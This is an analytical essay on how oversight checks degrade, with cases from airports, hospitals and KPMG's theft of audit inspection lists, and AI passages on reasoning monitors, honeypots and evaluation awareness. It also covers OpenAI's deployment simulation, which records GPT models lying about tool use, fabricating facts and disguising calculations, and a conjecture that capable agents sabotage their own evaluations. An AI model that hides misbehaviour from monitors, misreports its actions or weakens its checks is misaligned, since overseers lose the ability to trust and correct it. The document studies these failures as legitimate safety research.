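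The experts disagreed on several points that affect how bad this could get. One is whether companies will switch to models that reason in internal numbers instead of words. If they do, monitors will have no reasoning text to read, so developers' efforts to keep that text honest won't help. Another is how far models will develop concepts that people don't have, and how much that would matter. If models do develop such concepts, a monitor could read all of a model's reasoning and still not understand it.

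They also disagreed on whether honeypots provide meaningful evidence about misaligned behaviour. If Fable 5.2's result holds more widely, good behaviour in a honeypot will be only weak evidence of alignment, though bad behaviour will still be evidence of misalignment.

The remaining dispute is about training models to help with their own oversight, for instance by confessing when they have broken a rule. Many of the experts thought this could become a central method with enough effort, but the experts disagreed on whether the training would carry over to real use. A model might learn to confess only where it expects somebody to check. Researchers can verify a confession, or notice that one is missing, only when they already know what the model did, and they know this far more often in tests than in ordinary work.

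## How can a failing check be found before an accident?

A record of passes and failures doesn't show how many unsafe cases got through, because nobody knows which cases were unsafe. One way to deal with this is a seeded test, in which someone places cases with known answers among the real ones, without telling the reviewer, and counts how many the reviewer misses. Anthropic did this when it planted dangerous commands in its coding study.

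Many airports test throughout the day whether baggage screeners are missing threats. Software called threat image projection occasionally adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. The projections also help by making threats appear more often, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

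### How many seeded faults are enough?

Suppose a reviewer catches all 30 faults that a manager has planted. A reviewer who misses 10% of faults would still have a 4% chance of doing that (0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times). With a miss rate of 9.5% the chance is 5%, the usual cut-off for ruling something out. So after 30 catches in a row, the miss rate could still be nearly 10%. In general, if a reviewer catches all n seeded faults, the highest miss rate still possible at 95% confidence is

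1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The last column of this table gives the number of bags a screener would have to examine if 2.9% of them contained a projection, as at one European airport:

| Seeded faults, all caught | Highest miss rate still possible | Bags to examine |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 340 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3,400 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,300 |

If the reviewer misses three of the 30, the true miss rate could be as high as 24%. Detecting a decline takes even more cases, because it means comparing two periods. A manager needs about 435 seeded faults in each period to have an 80% chance of noticing that a miss rate has risen from 5% to 10%. Few organisations can plant that many for every reviewer. An organisation can instead combine a team's results, but then it won't learn which members are struggling.

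Seeded faults also don't measure false alarms. A screener who flagged every bag would catch every projected threat but hold up every harmless bag too. To measure false alarms as well as misses, testers also have to plant harmless cases.

### Why seeded cases must look real

Suppose reviewers recognise half of the seeded faults as fakes and always catch those. If they miss 20% of the rest, the measured miss rate is 10%, half the true rate. Seeding more faults of the same kind makes the measurement more precise but doesn't correct the underestimate.

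*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined how well projections predict real performance. It compared four years of data from the European airport, covering 1.2 million projections and 728 screeners, with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more projections also caught more real items, so projections do measure something useful. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower share than for projections, so a screener who catches 90% of projections will probably catch fewer than 90% of real bombs.

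Average scores on the projections rose over the four years. By the end, screeners' scores were so similar that telling good screeners from weaker ones took 189 projections per screener, up from 93 at the start. Buser and colleagues couldn't determine whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned the pictures. It is plausible that they had learned the pictures, because a screener with an average workload would have seen about 2,760 projections in that time, drawn from two libraries of about 1,000 pictures each, and the airport guaranteed to replace only a tenth of the pictures each year.

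Some projections also look wrong. A bomb may appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found such flaws in about one in six pictures. They showed 600 of the pictures to 83 screeners, who spotted badly aligned threats more easily. But the overall effect was small. Without the misaligned pictures, the airport's miss rate would have been an estimated 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The flaws were much more common among loose items in a tray (45%) than in bags (7%), so the software could avoid many of them by projecting threats into fairly full bags.

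The crime laboratory in Houston, Texas, tests its analysts with fake cases made to look real. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the laboratory's quality team buys blood with a known alcohol content, removes the seller's label and packs the tubes in an ordinary police kit. The team then invents a suspect's name and Texas driving licence number, and sends the kit in through the police property room. Between 2015 and 2018, analysts completed 901 fake cases of various kinds and identified 51 as tests. They may have suspected others without saying so.

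Most laboratories rely on tests that analysts know about. In a 1977 American study, laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on declared ones, both missing things that were there and reporting things that weren't. But disguise requires a separate team and help from the police, and it limits what the laboratory can test. Houston's disguised fingerprint tests, for instance, involve only supposed burglaries and other non-violent crimes, because analysts would search prints from violent crimes in state and national databases, where the staff who provided the test prints are registered.

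### Covert tests at American airports

A covert test covers the whole checkpoint, including the scanners and the search by hand, while a projection tests only the person at the screen. In 2015, ABC News reported that screeners at American airports had failed 67 of 70 covert tests. In one test, an undercover agent set off an alarm, but the screeners who patted him down missed a fake explosive taped to his back. Two years later the failure rate was "in the ballpark" of 80%, according to an ABC News source quoted by Fortune (2017). Both figures were leaked, and the DHS Office of Inspector General (2017), which ran the later tests, confirmed weaknesses in the screeners, equipment and procedures in its official summary but left out the results, which are classified.

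Seventy tests are enough to show that a checkpoint is terrible. With 67 failures in 70, the true failure rate for tests of that kind is very probably between 88% and 99%. But even a perfect score on 70 tests would not show that a checkpoint is excellent, because its true miss rate could still be 4%.

The results also depend on how hard the testers make the tests. In the European airport's covert tests, the odds of catching an item in the hardest category were about an eighth of those in the easiest. The fall in the American failure rate from 95% to 80% could therefore reflect better screening or easier tests, and neither figure is comparable with the European one.

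Airport screeners can also learn to spot covert tests. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had local staff and a headquarters team carry out the same tests. *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that local testers recorded higher detection rates at checkpoints than the headquarters team did in each of three half-year periods. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests was standing at the checkpoint. At another, a screener told the auditors that colleagues often knew about a test because local officials always used the same bag.

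The TSA had been reporting the higher, local figures to the White House budget office as a measure of performance. According to a 2016 GAO report, the TSA had already found in 2015 that pass rates from an earlier covert programme were probably too high, and it hired a contractor to check them.

A separate TSA inspection office took more precautions. Its testers had detailed cover stories and told the airport's security director about the tests only just before starting. They tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round, because word of a test spreads quickly. According to the TSA's web page *Covert Testing*, officers still come to recognise the testers' methods, and the testers then have to invent harder ones.

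### Measuring the same thing in another way

In independent measurement, different people or instruments measure the same quantity. Examples are the comparison of local testers with a headquarters team and the surveys that asked English patients how long they had waited in A&E. The method measures the gap between two results, but someone still has to work out which is closer to the truth.

Hospitals usually measure hand-washing by having someone watch staff openly. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compared what open observers recorded at a hospital in Taiwan with what students recorded secretly during their normal training. The study matched 3,047 pairs of observations by occupation, department, place and time of day. Under open observation, staff cleaned their hands on 78% of the occasions when they should have,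 compared with 55% under secret observation.

The gap varied between groups:

| | Open observation | Secret observation |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 84% | 54% |
| Doctors | 68% | 57% |

A hospital that relied on open observation would conclude that its doctors needed more help than its nurses, although nurses appeared to do slightly worse when observed secretly. The comparison is imperfect because most of the open observers were nurses, while most of the secret ones were medical students, who had to memorise what they saw and write it down later.

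Sensors avoid some of these problems. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* describes a trial in two intensive care rooms in São Paulo. When people and sensors measured at the same time, their results differed by about five or six percentage points. People recorded rates of 56% and 65% in the two phases of the trial, but with no observer present, the sensors recorded only 40%. The difference between the two methods is too small to explain most of that drop. But sensors cost money to install, and counting how often staff wash their hands gives little evidence of whether they do it properly.

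### Surprise visits and suspicious records

An unannounced inspection measures ordinary conditions instead of prepared ones. The English hospitals that brought in extra staff for a measurement period could do so only because they knew the dates. The Taiwanese results only indirectly suggest how large the difference might be, because they compare staff with and without a visible observer, not with and without advance warning.

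An unannounced inspection is no longer a surprise once someone recognises the inspector. In *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs*, a hospital infection specialist describes a nurse who, when she saw the observers arrive, would warn colleagues to wash their hands. Some hospitals used students as observers instead, and nobody recognised them for about a month.

One visit also reveals little about other days. If a factory switches off a safety alarm on one day in ten, an inspector has a 10% chance of catching it in a single random visit and needs 29 visits for a 95% chance. Unannounced visits also interrupt work, and the inspector may arrive when the people with the answers are away. To save money, an inspectorate could visit only a random sample of sites without warning and compare the results with those of announced visits. A large gap would suggest that announced visits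 are poor evidence of how sites normally operate.

Analysts can sometimes detect a failing check without a site visit by looking for results that cluster just on the passing side of a threshold, like the spike at eight minutes in English ambulance records. Suppose a garage passes cars whose brakes score at least 50, and last year it recorded 40 scores of exactly 50 and eight of 49. If the two scores were equally likely, the chance of at least 40 of the 48 being 50s would be about one in 600,000.

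This method takes almost no work if the detailed records exist, but it shows only that something happens at the threshold. The mechanic may be inventing scores, or may be adjusting brakes that narrowly fail and testing them again, which makes the cars safer. The method also misses cheating that affects all scores alike, since a mechanic who added ten points to every car's score would leave no spike.

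### Replaying real conversations

AI models can recognise artificial tests much as screeners recognise a reused bag. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, describes a method that avoids most of the clues. The company calls it Deployment Simulation, and it works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model, and remove information that identifies the users.
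2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use another AI model to look for new kinds of misbehaviour, and to count how often each known kind occurs.
4. Treat those rates as a forecast, then repeat the count on real conversations after release.

The last step is unusual for a safety test, because it shows how wrong the forecast was. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the full results, which cover about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and several versions of GPT-5. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast would be about 15 or 7. These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

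| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the use of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Made-up facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser to do sums but presents this as a search. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found afterwards that a simulation would have revealed it before that model's release. But they then underestimated its rate in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21, which was their worst error.

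OpenAI's existing method uses difficult prompts that have caused trouble before. Williams and colleagues looked at the 13 cases in which the real rate of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive models. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, compared with seven for the difficult prompts.

A harder comparison is with simply assuming that nothing will change. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, and its average score was no better. It did win in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but nobody knows before a release which those will be, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on them. OpenAI had registered this comparison in advance, which makes the disappointing result more credible. (It also improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release,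 though before anyone looked at the outcomes.)

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. Agents are harder to simulate because their work depends on files and websites that keep changing, and an untested model could do damage if it had access to live systems. OpenAI therefore has a second model make up the tools' responses, using the original session and a copy of the code as a guide. When another model was asked to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost the same as guessing.

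The simulation also greatly reduces evaluation awareness. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of cases from ordinary evaluations. Its written reasoning mentioned oversight in about 0.1% of both real and simulated conversations, but in 62% to 76% of alignment tests. However, these averages come mostly from everyday requests, so they don't show that a model would fail to recognise a test in the rare situations where it could do serious harm.

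The method's main weakness is that it can miss rare harms. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including a case, and raising that chance to 95% would take 30 million. A product with 100 million conversations a day would average ten such failures daily. Old conversations also contain few requests that only a more capable model could fulfil, and some of the counts depend on people still being able to read the model's reasoning. For these reasons, OpenAI still uses adversarial tests.

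### Can outsiders do the same?

Only developers have recent private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. They had newer OpenAI models write a final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with real use.

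The forecasts based on WildChat were worse but still informative. Williams and colleagues report an average error of 2.4-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning, and without it the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though this difference could be due to chance.

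Sheahan and Carroll call the predictions "surprisingly accurate". That is fair for such old data, but 95% of the predictions were only within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely linked to agents. This is a serious limitation because WildChat is mostly short chats, and agents now do much of the work.

They also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that had also been tested with Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes situations, the two rankings were almost identical. This could mean that ordinary chats reveal something about dangerous behaviour, or that Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults. The judge was an OpenAI model, so it may have favoured OpenAI's models.

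An outside evaluator could use WildChat to notice that one chatbot misbehaves far more than another, but not to certify that an agent is safe. Because the conversations are public, developers could train on them, as they have with other benchmarks. Outsiders can't measure how much accuracy the method loses over time unless a developer keeps comparing the method's forecasts with private data.

### Which decisions has the check changed?

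All these methods measure whether a check detects problems. To find out whether its results still affect what people do, an investigator has to trace what happened after it detected a problem. This takes a few hours and a list of, say, the last 20 failing results. For each one, the investigator asks what people did next and whether they would have done the same after a pass.

Starting in 2015, TSA inspectors submitted nine weaknesses found in covert tests to a new process for fixing them. By September 2018, the agency had formally resolved none of them, according to GAO, and had sometimes taken up to seven months to decide which office was responsible. But a test can lead to changes that a count of formal decisions misses. After the 2015 results leaked, the head of the Department of Homeland Security ordered major changes and the TSA opened a training academy for screeners, ABC News reported.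 OpenAI says that Deployment Simulation has informed its release decisions, but its announcement gives no example of a decision that changed as a result.

A check can also be valuable without changing a decision. If electricians know that an inspector will test their wiring, they may do it properly, and the inspector will have nothing to reject. But the inspector's record would look the same if the inspections were worthless. A manager can tell a useful check from a worthless one by planting a fault and seeing whether the reviewer catches it and the person responsible acts on it. The café owner, for instance, could write nine degrees on the fridge sheet and see whether anyone throws out the rice.

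## Can the mechanisms of correction themselves be corrected?

Correction mechanisms are bodies or procedures whose job is to find and repair failing checks. They include inspectorates, regulators, and tests such as planting a false reading on the fridge sheet or a fake bomb in a suitcase. These mechanisms are checks too, and they can degrade like any other. Local officials gave away some covert tests at American airports, and a headquarters team, an inspectorate or a regulator can become predictable.

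### The regress argument

This suggests a discouraging argument with two premises:

- Any check that decisions depend on can degrade.
- A check on other checks is a check that decisions depend on.

A check on other checks can therefore degrade too, and so can any further layer added to check it.

The first premise has plenty of support from hospitals, aviation and AI testing. The second has one exception, a correction mechanism whose findings nobody acts on, but that exception is not reassuring. The conclusion therefore follows, but it shows only that oversight can fail, not that it eventually will or that extra layers are a waste of money. Any brake on a car can fail, but cars have two brake circuits because both rarely fail at the same time. To show that oversight will fail, the argument needs another premise, such as that layers usually fail together or that nobody repairs a failed layer.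 Whether such a premise is true will vary by industry and can only be settled with evidence.

Suppose two layers each miss 20% of unsafe cases. If their misses are independent, 4% of unsafe cases get past both, but if they miss mostly the same cases, close to 20% do. Most real pairs are probably somewhere in between. Say that 100 of 1,000 unsafe cases are of a kind that neither layer can recognise, and each layer also misses a random 100 of the other 900. Each layer's miss rate is then 20%, and about 111 cases get past both. A third layer like these would only bring that down to about 101. A much less accurate third layer, which misses a random half of all unsafe cases but has no blind spot, would bring it down to about 56.

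Adding a mediocre check that fails for different reasons than the existing ones can be worth more than adding another good check of the same kind. Checks can differ in what their staff gain from a pass, how they look for problems, and who can put pressure on them. Bevan and Hood thought that semi-independent bodies could make English hospital targets more credible, but only precariously, because most of the bodies had limited independence.

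### Who audits the auditors?

Financial auditing is a good test of the argument because it has several layers of checks and there are published figures about them. A company's managers draw up its accounts, and an outside accounting firm audits them. Because the company pays the firm, the firm has a reason not to upset it. American accounting firms used to review one another's work. Then the energy company Enron, which had hidden enormous debts, collapsed in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts, and Andersen staff had shredded documents.

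Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audits. The board inspects the largest firms every year and has to publish a report on each. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, oversees the board, appoints its members, and approves its budget and rules.

The new layer had different incentives from the old one. Public companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, so its inspectors don't need the firms' business. Its methods are less independent than its funding, because inspectors rely heavily on the auditor's own working papers and on interviews with the audit team, so the firm under inspection produces much of the evidence.

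The most widely used result is the deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. PCAOB (2026) cautions in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts are wrong. Ho and Flook (2026) explain in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* that inspectors choose most audits because they look risky. The rate therefore does not estimate the share of all audits that are deficient.

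The "Big Four" firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC) audit companies that make up about 80% of the American stock market by value. The figures for 2013 and 2014 come from the trade site Going Concern, which took them from the Wall Street Journal, and those for 2020 to 2024 from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025):

| Year of inspection | Big Four audits with a deficiency |
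|---|---|
| 2013 | 39% |
| 2014 | 35% |
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

A rate that more than doubles in two years and then falls by more than two-thirds in another two is hard to interpret. The audits may have changed, or which audits were inspected, or how strict the inspectors were. The inspector's rising pass rate in the first section is hard to interpret for the same reason, but here the inspectors are checking audits, which are themselves a check.

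### How KPMG staff obtained the inspection lists

KPMG's own deficiency rate rose from 22% in 2010 to 46% in 2013 and 54% in 2014, according to Going Concern's *KPMG 2018 PCAOB inspection report*. SEC officials strongly criticized the firm, and it made better inspection results a priority. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB official who had worked on the team inspecting KPMG. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019) describes what followed, and KPMG admitted the facts in the order.

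KPMG's new recruit brought the confidential list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year. The list came too late for KPMG to change much, because it had already locked nearly all the files. In March 2016, a PCAOB inspector who had just missed a promotion phoned a former colleague at KPMG and read out the names of 13 clients whose audits were due for inspection.

This time the files were still open, because the standards gave auditors 45 days after signing a report to assemble the paperwork, though they had to finish the audit work before signing. Senior KPMG staff used those days to have the papers for seven banks reviewed again, and audit teams revised them. To hide the purpose, one partner told colleagues that the reviews were routine work on all 35 banks in an internal quality programme.

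For years the PCAOB had criticised how KPMG audited banks' allowances for bad loans. In the 2016 inspections it made no comment on the banks' general allowances, and it found two of the bank audits so good that it wanted to learn why. After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected ten other KPMG bank audits as replacements and found deficiencies in this area in six. The sample was small and the banks were different, but luck probably does not explain the whole difference. A senior partner involved had worried that without another list, the deficiencies would return and be difficult to explain.

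The scheme came to light through a KPMG partner, not the PCAOB's inspectors. In February 2017 the same source supplied a list of 47 audits, and the partner, who received a warning about one of them, began to suspect where it had come from. Her suspicions reached the firm's management, which told the PCAOB. In the regress argument, each check has to be corrected by a higher one, but here someone inside the inspected firm exposed a fault in the inspections.

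Other corrections went less well. In 2017 the SEC ordered KPMG's auditors to take extra training after a failed audit of an oil and gas company. KPMG's training ended with exams, and staff at every level of seniority shared the answers, including those for the training the SEC had ordered. Until late 2015, some had also lowered the pass mark by editing it in an exam's web link, and a few passed with less than a quarter of their answers right.

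KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). An appeals court ruled in 2022 that confidential regulatory information is not "property" under the wire fraud law. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports that courts then vacated the convictions of four people who had pleaded guilty in the criminal cases, and the government dropped its case against two others.

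The most concrete repair was a small change at KPMG, which now locks its electronic files within two business days of issuing a report. A stolen list would still help a firm while an audit is under way, but the firm would have far less time to polish the papers afterwards.

### The audit regulator in 2026

The PCAOB's position has since become much weaker. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has replaced all but one of the board's members. It also cut the 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362 million and the chair's pay by 52%, CFO Dive reports. The PCAOB has approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). It brought 37 disciplinary cases in 2025, down from 51 the year before, most of them before its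 chair left in July (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*). *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the PCAOB was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

That same month, the PCAOB published the 8% rate. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the board for 12 years, asks in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) whether the firms had improved or the regulator had become more lenient. He calculates that a fall from 20% to 8% would happen by chance about once in 14,000. Ernst & Young's rate dropped from 28% to 5% in one year. The PCAOB had celebrated a smaller improvement in 2025 with a press release and a staff study, but it published no explanation for this one.

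Kramer also finds the dates odd. In 2025 all four reports carried the same February date, but in 2026 the dates ran from 21 May to 22 July. Firms may challenge a draft report, and the board can then change it, so some firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings. That process is secret by law. Kramer admits this is speculation, but he considers a sudden improvement at all four firms even more speculative.

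The evidence for the improvement is stronger than Kramer allows. His comparison starts in 2022, but the Big Four's deficiency rate was only 12% in 2020, and Deloitte's was 4%. The PCAOB's acting chair reported better preliminary results during 2025, before most of the new board took office. Ernst & Young attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Inspectors also still faulted about a third of the audits they inspected at the next two largest firms and, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026), 66% of the audits of brokerage firms they inspected. But these last figures are weak evidence against Kramer, because he suspects leniency towards the largest firms in particular.

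The PCAOB could test whether its inspection standard has changed by mixing some files from 2023 with recent ones, hiding the earlier results, and giving them all to its current inspectors. If they found far fewer deficiencies in the old files than their predecessors had, the standard would have changed. That alone wouldn't show which standard was better. Perhaps the earlier inspectors wrote up trivial faults and the SEC, whose job includes correcting the PCAOB, was right to intervene.

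The structure is worrying whatever explains the 8%. The SEC chooses the PCAOB's members, sets its budget, approves its rules and can review its findings, so pressure on the SEC can reach every part of the PCAOB. The two layers of oversight may be only about as independent as the two checks with the shared blind spot.

The PCAOB is also changing what it inspects. In its *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan*, it promised to concentrate more on firms' quality control systems. This could prevent faults across thousands of audits that inspectors never examine. It also resembles the audits Power described, which examine an organisation's arrangements for checking itself. In September 2026, the PCAOB voted to stop requiring the biggest firms to give outsiders a role in their quality control systems, a change that needs the SEC's approval (PCAOB, 2026). If inspectors rely more on a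 firm's internal controls while fewer outsiders watch those controls, the layers of oversight become more alike.

### What became of the reforms after Nimrod?

The Military Aviation Authority, set up after Haddon-Cave's inquiry, gave British military flying a regulator separate from the teams that manage the aircraft, though it belongs to the same ministry. The authority's manual on safety cases lists the errors in the Nimrod document, so people who write safety cases today can learn from them, but the manual can't show whether they do.

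Haddon-Cave recommended that the regulator own the safety case for each type of aircraft and share the writing of it with the armed forces. Safety cases would then have been written by people who knew the aircraft, rather than by consultants who had never seen it. But the check would also have been less independent, because a regulator is in a poor position to reject a safety case it owns.

Years without a similar accident wouldn't settle whether the reforms worked. Suppose that without the reforms, the armed forces would lose an aircraft this way once every 30 years on average. Even if the reforms had changed nothing, there would be a 59% chance of no such loss in the next 16 years. Sixteen years without a loss would therefore raise the odds that the reforms had removed the danger by a factor of only 1.7.

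Haddon-Cave counted cuts and a major reorganisation at the ministry between 2000 and 2005 among the causes of the accident, because they distracted people from safety. Reformers also tend to reorganise things, so their reforms could cause the same kind of distraction. This is a reason to watch the PCAOB closely over the next few years, whatever one thinks of its new direction.

### Remedies and how they fail

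Bevan and Hood recommend making checks less predictable. They give the example of speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are switched on or what speed triggers them. The rules for such checks can still be public, as they are in a lottery. The KPMG case is good evidence that surprise matters, since inspections found much less when the firm knew what was coming. It also shows that surprise fails when the list of planned inspections leaks. The PCAOB could choose more of its inspections at random after firms have locked their files, but it would then spend less time on the riskiest audits.

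Bevan and Hood also want auditors to check the data behind performance figures, and inspectors to visit in person as well as study statistics. Statistical monitoring can look more effective in hindsight than it would have been in use. One method, applied to old records, would have identified the murderous doctor Harold Shipman in 1988. But if Shipman had known the threshold, he would probably have kept his numbers below it, while many innocent doctors came under suspicion. Visits cost more, which is one reason they tend to disappear. When Bevan and Hood were writing, the health service was moving towards self-assessment and readily available data.

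An expiry date forces someone to justify a check instead of letting it continue out of habit. This works only if whoever set the date sticks to it. Congress, for example, lifted its own deadline for cockpit alerts when that deadline was about to stop two Boeing aircraft. Expiry dates also make it easier for powerful opponents to end a check. The PCAOB survived 2025 because abolishing it required both houses of Congress to act. If its mandate had been due to expire that year, its opponents would only have had to block a renewal. Expiry dates therefore suit benchmarks and forms better than regulators.

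Much of what is known about failing checks comes from independent accident investigators, who found, for example, that reports on the Nimrod went unread and that injury rates at Texas City were misleading. These investigators have time, access and no stake in the original decision. But they arrive after people have died, and other organisations may not learn from their findings. The Ministry of Defence and its contractors repeated mistakes that Lord Cullen had already described in his report on the railways.

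Outsiders can find faults earlier if they get access. In October 2026, METR found gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and OpenAI then extended the system's coverage. But the company being examined usually decides how much outsiders may see. For a separate METR investigation of OpenAI's agents, the company at first allowed two days on its premises, according to a passage quoted in a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*. It later invited the investigators back twice because the first data had been inadequate. The engineers who tested Volkswagen's cars on the road didn't need the company's permission, because anyone can get hold of a car, whereas outsiders can't get hold of an unreleased model unless its developer lets them.

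Insiders already have access, so an obvious remedy is to protect those who report problems. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where staff give inspectors a useful tip on nearly every visit. At KPMG, an uneasy partner brought down a scheme that the inspectors had missed. Yet nobody had reported the firm's widespread exam cheating to the ethics hotline before the firm began to investigate it. People may find it easier to report a few senior colleagues than something many of their colleagues do. Reporting also works only if the recipient acts. Roger Boisjoly warned in writing about the shuttle's seals, but Challenger still launched on its last flight.

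All these remedies take the purpose of the check for granted. The American organisational theorist Chris Argyris compared ordinary correction to a thermostat, which turns on the heating whenever the room is colder than the setting. In what he called double-loop learning, people also ask whether the setting is right. KPMG's senior staff focused on lowering a high deficiency rate. They could have asked what a good audit of a bank requires and let the rate fall as the audits improved. OpenAI came closer to double-loop learning when it stopped trying to raise its score on SWE-bench Verified and examined what the score meant.

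Giving up on a goal can look just like learning that it was the wrong one. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to hold back whatever its rivals did could be described either way, and so could the PCAOB's turn towards quality control systems. It helps if somebody who gains nothing from the easier goal has to approve the change, and if the organisation keeps measuring the old goal for a few years. The evidence for double-loop learning is also thinner than for the other remedies. Cases that fit the idea are easy to find afterwards, but they don't show that organisations which try it end up with better checks.

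### What if the agent weakens the check?

In the proven part of their theory, which covers what they call the Goodhart regime, Wang and Huang treat the evaluation as fixed. An AI agent shifts its effort towards whatever the evaluation measures, and its designers can respond by measuring more. Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would enter a "Campbell regime", in which it spends part of its effort on making its work harder to evaluate. If the designers then improved the evaluation, the agent might weaken it faster.

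The conjecture is that below some threshold of capability, an agent gains more from working on the task than from interfering with the evaluation, so it leaves the evaluation alone. Above the threshold, extra work on the task brings so little that the agent gains more by interfering. The conjecture also holds that designers may then get worse results from a more capable agent, which Wang and Huang call a capability trap.

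Their earlier model can illustrate this. Take the same coding agent, with the pull of the score again at 0.8. This time the evaluation measures both speed and security, so the agent divides its effort equally. Suppose that for one unit of effort the agent can blind the evaluation to security, and that the whole reward then depends on speed. Blinding the evaluation pays once the agent has more than about 2.56 units of effort:

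| Agent's total effort | Does it blind the evaluation? | Total value of its work |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | No | 2.24 |
| 2.6 | Yes | 1.40 |
| 4.0 | Yes | 1.91 |
| 5.1 | Yes | 2.24 |

A slight increase in the agent's capability reduces the value of its work by more than a third, and its capability has to double before the designers recover the lost value.

The result depends on what happens to the reward for security when the evaluation no longer measures security. If the reward disappears, the agent loses by preventing the measurement and never does so, however capable it is. This harmless case is the one in the model that Wang and Huang use for their proofs, where an unmeasured quality brings no reward. The conjecture needs gaming to bring an additional reward, which they assume it does.

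Wang and Huang acknowledge that they haven't proved that a threshold exists in general, because they haven't shown that the net benefit of interference keeps rising with capability. They also assume that an evaluation never covers more as agents become more capable. They reason that longer and more complicated work is harder to judge, which is plausible, but designers can also use more capable models as evaluators. They offer no experiments, and they say economists have never cleanly observed people degrading their own evaluation in this way.

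The KPMG case is fairly close to the conjecture. Its staff worked to learn what the inspectors would examine and to revise the files, which made the inspections less informative. But they did this because the firm was doing badly, whereas the agent in the conjecture interferes because it is already so good at the task that more work on it brings little. If weak performers have as much reason to interfere as strong ones, a developer can't assume a model is safe from this problem just because its capability is below some threshold.

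The calculation also suggests a defence, which is to give no reward for any quality that the evaluation can't assess. This requires evaluators to notice when they can no longer assess something. The PCAOB's inspectors did not notice in 2016, when KPMG had re-reviewed the papers for a group of bank audits and the inspectors chose two of those audits as examples to learn from.
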